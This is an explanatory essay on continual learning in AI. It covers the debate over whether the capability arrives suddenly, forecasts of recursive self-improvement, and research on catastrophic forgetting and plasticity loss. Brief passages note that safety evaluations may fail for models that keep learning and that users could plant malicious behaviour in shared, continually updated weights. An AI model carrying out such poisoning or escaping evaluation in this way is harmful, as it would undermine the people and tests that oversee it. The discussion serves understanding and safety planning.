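# Continual learning in AI: one breakthrough or several partial capabilities

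## What continual learning is and why it matters whether it comes all at once

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep improving from experience after its developer has released it, without losing what it could already do. People do this all their lives, but large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly do not. They learn during a long and costly training process, and after the developer ends it, everyone uses the same finished product. Computer scientists have studied the problem for decades, usually on small neural networks. In 2025 it became part of the debate over how soon AI might do whole jobs as well as people, and how suddenly that might happen.

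Some people expect a single advance to supply continual learning as a whole and to cause a jump in what AI can do and in the risks it poses (the sudden-arrival argument). Others expect several separate abilities, each useful for some kinds of work and each improving gradually (the piecemeal view). A fair amount of safety planning depends on which view is right. Developers test a model before release and assume that people will use the same model they tested. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who warned at Davos in January 2026 that this assumption fails for a model that keeps learning, so earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". If continual learning develops gradually, testers will see weak versions first and can change their methods, but they may not get that chance if it arrives all at once.

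### Weights, training and the context window

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network text, measures how badly it predicts the next piece, and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of pieces, and what the model can do afterwards depends on the final weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller scale, using examples the developer chooses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and the training program adjusts the weights to make whatever led to success more likely.

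Deployment is the period when a trained model is in use, by customers or inside the company that made it. The model's weights normally stay frozen during this period, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them. If it seems to remember a user from last month, that is because ordinary software saved some facts in a database and added them to the model's input. Freezing the weights is partly a precaution. If every piece of feedback altered the model, Transformer noted, hostile users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones would probably weaken its original training.

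A deployed model does have a context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the conversation so far, with the model's own replies, and any documents the user has supplied. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, already an old model, could hold about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. Models can get better at a task by using material in the window, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), gave an example from writing an essay with a model, passage by passage. The model's first few suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote them and showed it the rewrites, its next suggestions were good. The model lost its grasp of that style when the session ended.

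So there are two places for a lesson to go, and they have opposite faults. Patel put numbers on the contrast a year later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), using Meta's Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights. For each token in its context window, that model stores about 320 kilobytes of working data. Its training squeezed 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, which comes to

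(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

The context window therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token. This ratio provides little direct evidence about understanding, but it does explain the tradeoff. A model can learn from a single remark in context, but the memory it needs grows with every word it reads. Training compresses the material into a lasting form that takes up no extra memory, although it needs far more examples to teach the model anything.

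### What counts as continual learning

An AI system is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. Whether a system meets this definition is close to a yes-or-no question, but how good it is at continual learning is a matter of degree. That depends on how often it updates, how much useful knowledge or skill it gains from a given amount of experience, and how much of its existing ability it keeps as it updates. A system that learned a little every working day would do better on the first measure than one that learned from a large batch of records twice a year.

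A lesson is "persistent" if the system doesn't lose it by returning to an earlier state, as happens when a chat closes and the next one starts blank. Losing a lesson because a later one overwrites it is forgetting, which comes under what updates leave intact. A persistent lesson doesn't have to last forever. If a model could hold a four-month project in its context window, the lessons would last as long as the project needed them, even if the developer then wiped the session.

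The updates can go into any of five places. Take an AI system that a podcast has hired as its video editor:

- **Weights.** The developer retrains the model on records of its editing sessions.
- **Context window.** One very long session holds the past week's transcripts, cuts and complaints.
- **Memory bank.** The editor saves notes outside the model and looks them up when they seem relevant. The notes may be plain text or stored numerical data.
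- **Scaffold.** This is the program that calls the model and decides in what order it does things. Someone, perhaps the model itself, changes it so that the editor always reads the whole transcript before making the first cut.
- **Tools.** The editor writes a small program that lines up two audio tracks, and keeps it for next time.

Weak continual learning already exists by this definition. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, keep files of instructions and lessons from one session to the next, and chatbots save their users' preferences. People who say continual learning "hasn't arrived" must mean some stronger form, but they don't all mean the same one.

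### Four abilities in one video editor

In June 2025 Patel used video editing as a test of whether an AI can learn on the job as a person does. The AI would pass if, after six months, it understood the host's preferences, the channel and the audience as well as a human editor would. Patel gave even odds of that by 2032. A human who passes has done at least four different things, and we can imagine an AI that can do only one of them.

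Suppose the editor has persistent memory and nothing else. Asked in month six why the March episode has no music under its opening, it can find the message in which the host complained. But it still edits with the skill it had on its first day, plus a large file of notes to consult. Patel compares this to a saxophone class in which each student tries the instrument once, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next beginner. However good the notes get, no beginner will play Charlie Parker from them. Notes also leave things out. Patel found that a coding agent would undo an optimization they had worked hard on together, because its summary had dropped the reason for it. Others think good enough notes and long enough contexts will still cover most jobs.

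An editor with only skill acquisition has the opposite problem. After six months, it finds the best thirty seconds of a two-hour interview far more reliably and has mastered editing software that was new to it. But it starts each week without knowing whose podcast it is editing. Its older skills aren't protected either, so after a spring spent on short vertical clips for phones, it may be worse at editing full episodes, a mild case of what researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

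Personalization alone would produce an editor that suits this host from the first cut, leaving in long pauses, avoiding zooms and writing dry captions. It could also suit a second client with the opposite tastes without confusing the two. But it would not become more competent over time, so if it could not make an animated map at the start, it would still be unable to months later.

The last ability is resistance to forgetting. An editor with only this ability would do everything as well in month six as in month one, but nothing better, and the same is true of any frozen model. Resistance to forgetting is useful only alongside one of the other abilities, because it limits the damage that new learning does to existing skills.

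These capabilities overlap. A saved note that the host hates background music is both memory and personalization, and a strong enough taste for a certain kind of story can become a skill. The list may also be incomplete. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to gather its own training data from its experience and identify for itself the problem it faces. A human editor does this when she notices, without being told, that viewers leave during the sponsor's message. An announcement that "AI can now learn on the job" could be true of any of the first three editors, even though a client would get something very different from each.

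### The sudden-arrival argument

Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. Current models lack one ability, learning from experience on the job, and this lack is the main thing that keeps them from doing whole jobs.
2. One advance will supply that ability.
3. Once supplied, it will work across domains: a system that can learn video editing on the job can learn accounting, or AI research, in the same way.
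4. The resulting gain will come too fast for competitors, or for the people responsible for safeguards, to adjust.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the best case for the second premise. The post argues that the parts exist and only the link between them is missing. Today's systems have two kinds of superhuman memory, the knowledge in their weights and the hundreds of pages in their context windows, "yet no pathway connects them". If new techniques can connect them at scale and no other large obstacle turns up, human-level AI may be closer than most people assume.

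Patel gave the classic statement of the third and fourth premises in June 2025. Unlike human employees, copies of an AI that learned on the job could pool what they learned. With copies working throughout the economy, one system would be "basically learning how to do every single job in the world". Patel wrote that such a system "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", with no further advance in algorithms. A superintelligence here means an AI better than the best people at more or less everything.

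Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a reply to Patel that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ basic operations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon be running training jobs of 10²⁷, about three thousand times as many. If a machine ever learned as much from each experience as a capable person does, using a similar amount of computation, the hardware to make it vastly superhuman would already exist.

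However, Greenblatt used the figures to point out that efficient learning might require a great deal of computation, which would make the jump slower. Greenblatt also doubted the first premise. He thought that models at the time fell short on most useful tasks because they were poor agents or confused, and that better learning on the job would not have fixed this.

Patel did not accept the whole argument either. Patel expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models once somebody solved the problem, but also expected plenty of warning. Companies have every reason to ship an innovation early, so the public would see a broken version of continual learning well before one that worked as it does in people. This is consistent with the first and third premises but weakens the fourth, at least for safeguards, because people could test them on the broken version.

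### Forecasts, and how they have aged

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in the summer of 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, went further in December 2025 and predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. With under four weeks of the year left, that forecast looks wrong if "satisfying" is read strictly, though Douglas did not say exactly what he meant by it.

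Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was much more cautious. In October 2025 Karpathy estimated that the remaining work would take about a decade. That estimate covered several defects, including weak computer use and lack of intelligence, though people often quote it as a forecast about continual learning alone. On continual learning, Transformer reported Karpathy's view that the field was "three or four or five" big papers away. The number was offhand, but it was more than one, which fits poorly with the second premise.

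The essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, also from October 2025, comes closest to that premise, but the breakthrough it describes is less dramatic. It compares GPT-4 and GPT-5 with human abilities across a set of broad domains, and long-term memory storage is the only one in which both score zero. Ordinary engineering could probably close the other gaps. According to the essay, closing the memory gap needs a breakthrough, but a standard one, comparable to OpenAI's o1-preview, the 2024 model that introduced step-by-step reasoning. It probably doesn't need a new paradigm.

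Patel's position has changed several times. By December 2025, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel had dropped the second premise and thought that solving continual learning would not be "a singular one-and-done achievement". Patel expected it to progress like in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 and which developers have been improving ever since. Some company would probably release something called continual learning within a year, and it would be real progress, but reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said that whoever got there first would have won, "game set match". Patel agreed that this would follow if a complete solution appeared suddenly, but gave two reasons to expect otherwise. Rivals would try the first version, work out how it worked and copy it. Experience would also bring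 diminishing returns, because a thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their first jobs, but the millionth would seldom meet anything that the others had missed.

In the June 2026 essay, Patel sketched how continual learning might work by the end of 2027. An AI works beside someone for a week within a single context window. If the user approves of the result, the developer trains the underlying model to make the same predictions without the week's context as it made with it. This transfers what the AI learned during the session into the model's weights. Patel also suggested a more speculative method, "dreaming", in which the model builds simulations of its workplace and practises in them. Patel left open whether the solution would be the first method, dreaming, a technique still unknown or some combination of them.

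The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August, includes two predictions about safety. One is that rules that focus on the point between training and release will stop making sense once a model changes daily, so regulators would do better to inspect companies every month or quarter. The other is that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, will need methods for weights that keep changing, including defences against users who plant malicious behaviour in a shared model. A third prediction is that AI minds will grow more diverse as their experiences diverge.

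The other five are about business, and they lean back towards the fourth premise:

- The best model will attract the most work, learn the most from it and pull further ahead.
- Companies will feel pressure to release their strongest models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June, and in a world of continual learning that would mean four months of lost lessons.
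- Customers will find it costly to switch, because switching would mean firing an employee who knows the business.
- AI companies will offer discounts to customers who let the models learn from their work, and may withhold the best models from those who refuse.
- Large organizations will get personalized weights far more cheaply than individuals. By Patel's estimate, hardware runs one set of weights efficiently only when it serves more than 2,400 streams of text at once, and a lone user with a private set might pay a hundredfold penalty in computing.

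Eight months earlier, Patel had expected competition to eliminate any such lead. The two views are compatible if rivals can copy a learning method within months but cannot copy the experience a competitor's model has already gained. The value of that experience then depends on how quickly its returns diminish, and Patel had offered only a hunch about that.

Working researchers tended to describe continual learning as something that would arrive gradually. In September 2026, Patel brought three of them together for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*: John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI; Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which runs a platform for training models. According to 张's Chinese account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), O'Neill said that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of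 small updates. The three expected the gap between new versions to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and finally an hour, and would call continual learning solved only when the gap reached an hour.

Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. The forecast changed because of AI's results in mathematics, where it had been solving famous open problems at a startling rate, and not because of progress in continual learning. Patel had come to think that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics these systems are good at, with clear measures of success and many ideas that a tireless search could find. Patel still thought that models lacked continual learning. On 24 November, Patel (2026), in *Responding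 to objections to recursive self-improvement*, wrote that a current model "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Patel expected automated research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and expected this to produce generally capable systems.

This reverses Patel's position of December 2025, when he called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's capacity to learn might discover how to build that capacity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, had been urging a version of that idea on him since June 2025. If the idea is right, the first premise is much weaker, because models can transform AI research while they still lack the ability. The piecemeal view also offers less comfort than people tend to take from it, because memory, skill, personalization and protection against forgetting could arrive separately,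 each in a broken version first, and still all arrive within the same twelve months.

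## Why neural networks forget, and why they can stop learning

Training a neural network on something new tends to damage what it could already do, often badly and very quickly. This is a problem for the obvious way to let a deployed model learn, which is to keep training it. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the effect on small networks in 1989, as did Roger Ratcliff in 1990, and researchers have since called it catastrophic forgetting. The damage was worse than people had expected. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed that the many small weight changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks.

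The networks forgot the first task because they learned the two tasks one after the other, not because they lacked the capacity for both. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that the same network can learn both tasks if training mixes their examples together.

### A network with one weight

Take the smallest possible network, with a single weight w that is also its output. The right output is 1 for task A and 3 for task B, so the losses, which measure the error on each task, are

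L_A = (w − 1)² and L_B = (w − 3)².

Training on A brings w to 1, where A's loss is zero. The network is then trained on B alone, and each step moves w a little further down the slope of B's loss until w reaches 3. By then A's loss has risen from 0 to 4, because the second round of training doesn't involve task A and so nothing keeps w near 1.

One remedy is to add a penalty, λ(w − 1)², for leaving the old value. The total loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

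2(w − 3) + 2λ(w − 1) = 0, which gives w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ).

The number λ sets the balance between stability (keeping A) and plasticity (learning B). With λ = 0 the network forgets A completely, and with a huge λ it never learns B. With λ = 1 it ends at w = 2, with a loss of 1 on each task. Training on an equal mix of the two tasks also gives w = 2. No training method can do better on both tasks, because w can't be 1 and 3 at the same time.

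With a second weight, v, and a cue, c, that is 0 during task A and 1 during task B, the network's output becomes w + cv. Setting w = 1 and v = 2 solves both tasks perfectly, but training on B alone still doesn't reach that solution. If the network starts from w = 1 and v = 0, training on B raises both weights equally until w = 2 and v = 1. The network then solves B perfectly, but its loss on A has risen from 0 to 1, even though it had enough capacity for both tasks.

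The trade-off therefore applies only when two tasks need the same weights to have different values and the network lacks either spare weights or a cue to tell the tasks apart. Large language models have billions of weights, and prompts usually contain plenty of cues, so much of their forgetting is probably avoidable in principle. The hard part is steering training towards a solution that preserves the old task once the old examples are gone.

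### Springs and replay

In the two-weight network, the cue is 0 throughout task A, so task A depends only on w. A penalty on w alone therefore leads to the perfect solution, but an equal penalty on both weights prevents training from reaching it. With λ = 2, for instance, training stops at w = 1.5 and v = 0.5, and the network makes errors on both tasks.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this idea into a method for networks of any size, which they named elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns task B, it minimizes

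L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is one of the network's weights and θ*ᵢ is the value it had after task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply performance on A depends on that weight. The effect is like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, with the stiffest springs on the weights that matter most to A.

The DeepMind team first tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. Ordinary training erased what the network had learned about the first task. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the second task and retained the first. The team then trained an agent on ten Atari games, scored so that a total of 10 meant at least human level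 at all of them. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the agent could never play more than one game well at a time. With elastic weight consolidation it learned several, although it also had a few weights reserved for each game and a module that recognized which game was on, which in effect gave it a cue about the current task.

The main alternative was replay, which means keeping some old examples and mixing them into the new training. It resembles one theory of what the brain's hippocampus does. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical when there are many tasks, because the store of examples would have to grow with each one.

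That objection looks weaker now, at least for short sequences of tasks. In *When Skills Remain but Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, on five families of tool-using skills, one after another. With replay of only 100 examples from each earlier family, the model averaged 69%. With elastic weight consolidation, it averaged 9% and scored zero on every family except the last. Replay requires access to the old data, which people who adapt another company's model often don't have.

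Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, didn't help either. Qiu and colleagues tried eight rates without replay, and none produced a useful score on both the old family and the new one. At one of the slower rates, the model still scored 79% on the old family and 0% on the new one after 30 steps. Five steps later, it scored 0% on the old family and 19% on the new one. At the two slowest rates, it never learned the new family.

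### Forgotten, or out of reach

Five small steps can't have moved the weights far, so perhaps the lost skill was still there and the model had stopped using it. Qiu and colleagues tested this on a version of the model that failed all 408 requests from an old family. Each request called for a complete plan, with the right tools in the right order and the right details filled in. Adding only the official name of each skill needed raised the score from 0 to 69.85%. A wrong name from the same family raised it only to 6.86%, and a description of the skill left it at zero.

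The name gives away part of the answer, since it identifies the tool. But when the researchers gave the same names to the original Qwen3-8B, which had never trained on these skills, it picked the right tool 93% of the time and wrote no fully correct plans. The name therefore brought back something the trained model had learned in training and had apparently lost.

Supplying the name works less well as training goes on. Under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, the score with the name supplied fell from 77% to 59% in the first 20 steps on a new family, and to 55% by step 126. So the model first lost the ability to find the skill from an ordinary request, and then gradually got worse at carrying it out.

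Earlier researchers had seen signs of this with probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. A probe can often recover the answer to an old task when the network's own output is wrong. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, went further and found a case in which lost facts partly came back without being shown to the network again. They trained a small network on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, with a different set of possible hometowns, employers and so on for each group. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's set. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined for good.

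The collapse happened because questions such as "The hometown of [name] is" look much the same whoever they are about. Learning the new facts shifted the network's internal states for all such questions in one common direction, towards B's answers. A's facts were still distinct from one another, but B's answers now outscored them. Once the network had learned the new people individually, this common shift became a hindrance, and further training reversed most of it. The permanent loss came from small changes to individual facts that kept accumulating. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the network's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

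The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a real language model with about a billion weights. The old facts came back on their own only if the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with randomly chosen employers. When the model learned which companies made certain real products, the old facts stayed inaccessible. The kind of product is a clue to the kind of company, so the common push remained useful and training never undid it. Removing a single direction from each weight update brought most of the old facts back. This is worrying for continual learning, because the regularities that help a model learn new facts faster may also keep the old ones inaccessible. The result comes from only one model, though, and the test covered facts rather than skills.

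Some forgetting is much harder to reverse. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) studied models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and traced much of the forgetting to their output embeddings, the numbers a model uses to score each possible next token. The damage was concentrated in tokens that rarely appeared in the new data. Repairing those numbers afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the model had lost, but a one-line change to the training procedure prevented 39% to 68% of the loss in all seven setups where training was stable.

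### How far the model moves

If forgetting is partly a general shift in behaviour, the size of the shift should predict how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found this relationship in *RL's Razor*. They trained a three-billion-weight model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning had harmed the old abilities much less.

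Their measure of the shift was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model and the new one, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

D = E_x [ Σ_y π₀(y|x) log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ) ]

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the old model would give the answer y, and π(y|x) is the new model's probability. D is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model becomes unlikely to give answers that the old one would have given. D accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy experiment. The amount by which the weights changed predicted forgetting much less well, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation in the toy experiment, depending on the measure. One of those measures weighted each change by its Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does.

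The toy experiment also shows why the training method matters. A small network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even by naming any digit of the same kind, so "2" was a correct answer for a 4. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct answers the network already tends to give, so the network's behaviour changes little. Supervised training may train the network to give a correct answer that it would rarely have chosen. When the researchers did supervised training with the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour, the network forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning.

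Reinforcement learning doesn't always protect against forgetting. In the tool-using experiments, Qiu and colleagues found that a model trained with it scored zero on an old family after six steps on a new one, slightly sooner than with supervised training. This may be because the skills were really new to the model. In a pilot run without any supervised training, it never learned to write a fully correct plan unaided, so reinforcement learning had little to build on. Any method has to change a model a lot to teach it something far from its current behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody yet knows why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

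### When a network stops learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with very long sequences of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two categories from a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. After each pair, the researchers tested the network on that pair alone, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower its score. The networks got up to 88% right on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and sometimes worse.

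In another test, the group added five image categories at a time to a network's training until it had 100, and kept training it on all the earlier ones, which amounts to complete replay. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. A simulated ant-like robot learning to walk on a floor with constant friction did even worse. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt.

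The one-weight network can show one cause. Suppose it passes its weight through a function that turns negative numbers into zero, as units in many networks do. If an oversized training step leaves w at −1, the output is 0 and stays 0 when w changes slightly. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is zero here, so further training on task B can't bring w to 3. Researchers call such a unit dead. In one of the Alberta experiments, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. The surviving weights also tended to grow large, which slows learning, and many units came to duplicate one another.

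The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units while training continues. It rates each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. It gives a unit with a very low rating new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the reset doesn't disturb the rest of the network. The unit can't be reset again for a while, which gives it time to become useful. In the 100-category test, this method replaced about one unit in the 512-unit final layer every 200 updates, and it eliminated the loss of plasticity. Keeping all the weights small often helped too.

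A method that prevents forgetting can therefore fail to preserve a network's ability to learn. The 100-category test already used replay, and elastic weight consolidation makes a network's weights harder to change. Plasticity doesn't guarantee knowledge either, since a new network is fully plastic but hasn't been trained on anything yet.

It is less clear how much this matters for large language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights (leaving out those that represent the vocabulary) on eight languages in rotation, with five billion tokens at each turn. After each full round, they copied the model, measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese and then discarded it. Models of every size eventually became slower learners, though the larger ones took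 longer to reach that point. The formula that best fitted the results was

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of five-billion-token turns before the decline begins. Doubling the size of a model postpones the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts trouble after 1.8 trillion tokens.

Applied to the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, it gives roughly 60 trillion tokens, four times what Meta used for training. A company could then do a lot more training after release before running into the problem. But Llama 3 is more than 200 times the size of the largest model the researchers tested, so the prediction is only a rough guide. The decline also appeared in three of the smaller models when the researchers mixed all eight languages together from the start, so sudden changes of task can't be the whole explanation.

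### What scale has and hasn't fixed

Some researchers think the field has worried too much about both problems. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), Andrew Lampinen argues that studies of continual learning spent years on small networks with long lists of tasks, while larger models and pretraining were removing much of the difficulty. Language models go through several very different stages of training, from predicting internet text to imitating good answers to reinforcement learning. This would not work if each stage badly damaged the results of the one before. Wider networks also have less interference between tasks, partly because two tasks are less likely to change the same weights. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (2013), Mermillod and colleagues had already listed larger systems among the ways to reduce overlap between memories.

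Other evidence is less encouraging. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of what language models forget in the later stages of training, found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting for most abilities. Forgetting depended more on the combination of training method, data and the particular ability. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a study of robot-control models that also reviews the work on language models, concludes that pretraining reduces forgetting but doesn't by itself prevent it. More pretraining can even increase forgetting. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute this to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining, which leaves the model more easily damaged by small changes to its weights. The model that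 fell to zero on its old skills within a few steps had eight billion weights and extensive pretraining.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The success of ordinary training shows that developers can control forgetting when they choose the data, decide its order and can discard a run that goes wrong. A model learning on the job would have to learn from whatever data arrived, in the order it arrived. Lampinen accepts that scale has reduced interference but not eliminated it.

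Lampinen thinks the bigger weakness now is in using old learning to speed up new learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they can't reliably learn an unfamiliar field as efficiently as that experience would suggest. There is also no general method for carrying what they learn in context into later work.

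Preventing forgetting does not by itself enable a system to use earlier learning on new tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues observe that a system that always knows which task it is doing can avoid forgetting entirely by keeping a separate network for each task. But with separate networks, learning the piano would not help the system learn the violin.

Qiu and colleagues built a version of this that used fewer resources. They gave each family of skills its own small set of added weights, which they froze after training so that later training couldn't damage those skills. A simple text classifier chose which set to use. The system scored 66% on average, almost as well as replay. But even when the researchers chose the right set themselves, the model got only 45% of the everyday-life plans right, exactly as many as when it had first learned them. Each family still took 1,000 worked examples, and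 because every set started from the same frozen model, training on the first four families didn't help the model learn the fifth. Completely preventing catastrophic forgetting might therefore leave models no better at learning new skills.

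## How researchers define the problem in ways that do not match

Elastic weight consolidation worked on DeepMind's shuffled digits but failed on a language model's tool-using skills. Mixed results like these had puzzled researchers for some time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) cites two studies in which the method did well and two in which it failed dramatically. The results differed partly because researchers used the same images but gave the networks different problems to solve.

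### One set of digits, three questions

The usual example is Split MNIST. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and researchers divide the ten digits into five pairs. A network learns 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Researchers then test it on new images of all ten digits. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three versions of this test.

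- **Task-incremental.** The tester tells the network that the image comes from the second pair. The network only has to choose between 2 and 3.
- **Domain-incremental.** The tester doesn't reveal the pair. The network has to say whether the digit is the first or second member of its pair, which here means even or odd. It doesn't need to work out which pair it is looking at.
- **Class-incremental.** The tester doesn't reveal the pair, and the network has to say which of the ten digits it sees.

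The researchers ran many methods through all three versions, using similar networks and training throughout. These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one pair after another | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay, with 100 stored images of each digit | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
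| Training on all the pairs together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

A score of 20.6% is barely better than that of a network that remembers only the last pair. Such a network would score 20% on the class-incremental test, because it would get one pair right and four wrong. On the domain-incremental test, it could guess even or odd for the other four pairs, so it would average (100 + 4 × 50)/5 = 60%. Elastic weight consolidation scored only slightly higher than this network on both tests, but it was almost perfect on the task-incremental one.

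Some of this failure comes from never learning to distinguish classes from different tasks, rather than from forgetting. A network that learns to tell 0 from 1 and then 2 from 3 may retain both skills without ever having had to tell 1 from 2. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that penalizing weight changes can't teach it to do so, however well this preserves the old skill. Replay can, because it trains the network on old and new digits together.

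The 99% score is also less impressive than it looks. If the tester always reveals the pair, a designer can split the same number of weights among five separate networks, one for each pair, and these scored 99.6%. In a harder test with a hundred kinds of object, separate networks beat six of the eight methods that shared one network across tasks.

DeepMind's success with elastic weight consolidation came from a domain-incremental test, in which the network had to identify the digit in a shuffled image without information about which shuffle had been used. When van de Ven and Tolias repeated that test, the method scored 94%, but it scored only 25% when the network also had to identify the shuffle.

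The distinction also matters in practice. A video editor who receives each file with the client's name on it has a task-incremental problem. If she has to recognize the client from the footage, part of her problem is class-incremental. Giving a model a separate set of weights for each client doesn't remove that part, because the right set still has to be chosen for each file. According to the supplement to *Three types of incremental learning*, identifying the context is itself a class-incremental problem.

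### Boundaries, storage and computation

Split MNIST switches abruptly from one pair of digits to the next, and the training program usually knows when. Many methods rely on that signal. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, measures the importance of each weight when a task ends. In the same supplement, the researchers tried a more realistic stream in which each pair faded gradually into the next and the first pair came back at the end. They left out elastic weight consolidation because measuring importance at regular intervals instead would have taken too much computation. Ordinary training scored 43% on the class-incremental version, about twice its usual score, probably because the last part of the stream contained two pairs rather than one.

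Most tests also assume that old material never returns, though in most jobs it does. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) attributes several of the tests' problems to this assumption. In *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) give an example with no separate tasks. A robot pushing a box has to push in line with the box's centre of mass, which can be anywhere, depending on what is inside. As the robot meets new loads, it should even forget some of what it learned about old ones, if it learned that from too few examples.

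Rules about storage make a large difference, as the scores for replay suggest. Privacy law may forbid a company to keep old data. Researchers who allow storage count it in different ways. Some methods keep no old images but train a second network to imitate them. In the 2022 comparison, these methods used up to three times as many weights as the others. For this reason, *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing methods, sets the same memory budget for all of them.

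Another common rule is that a network may train on each example only once, unless it has stored the example. Researchers call this online learning, and the rule is meant to favour methods that could keep up with a fast stream of data. But a method can obey the rule and still be slow. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) cites GEM, a well-known online method that solves a separate optimization problem at each update. GEM took 5,238 seconds to train on a benchmark that ordinary training finished in 105 seconds.

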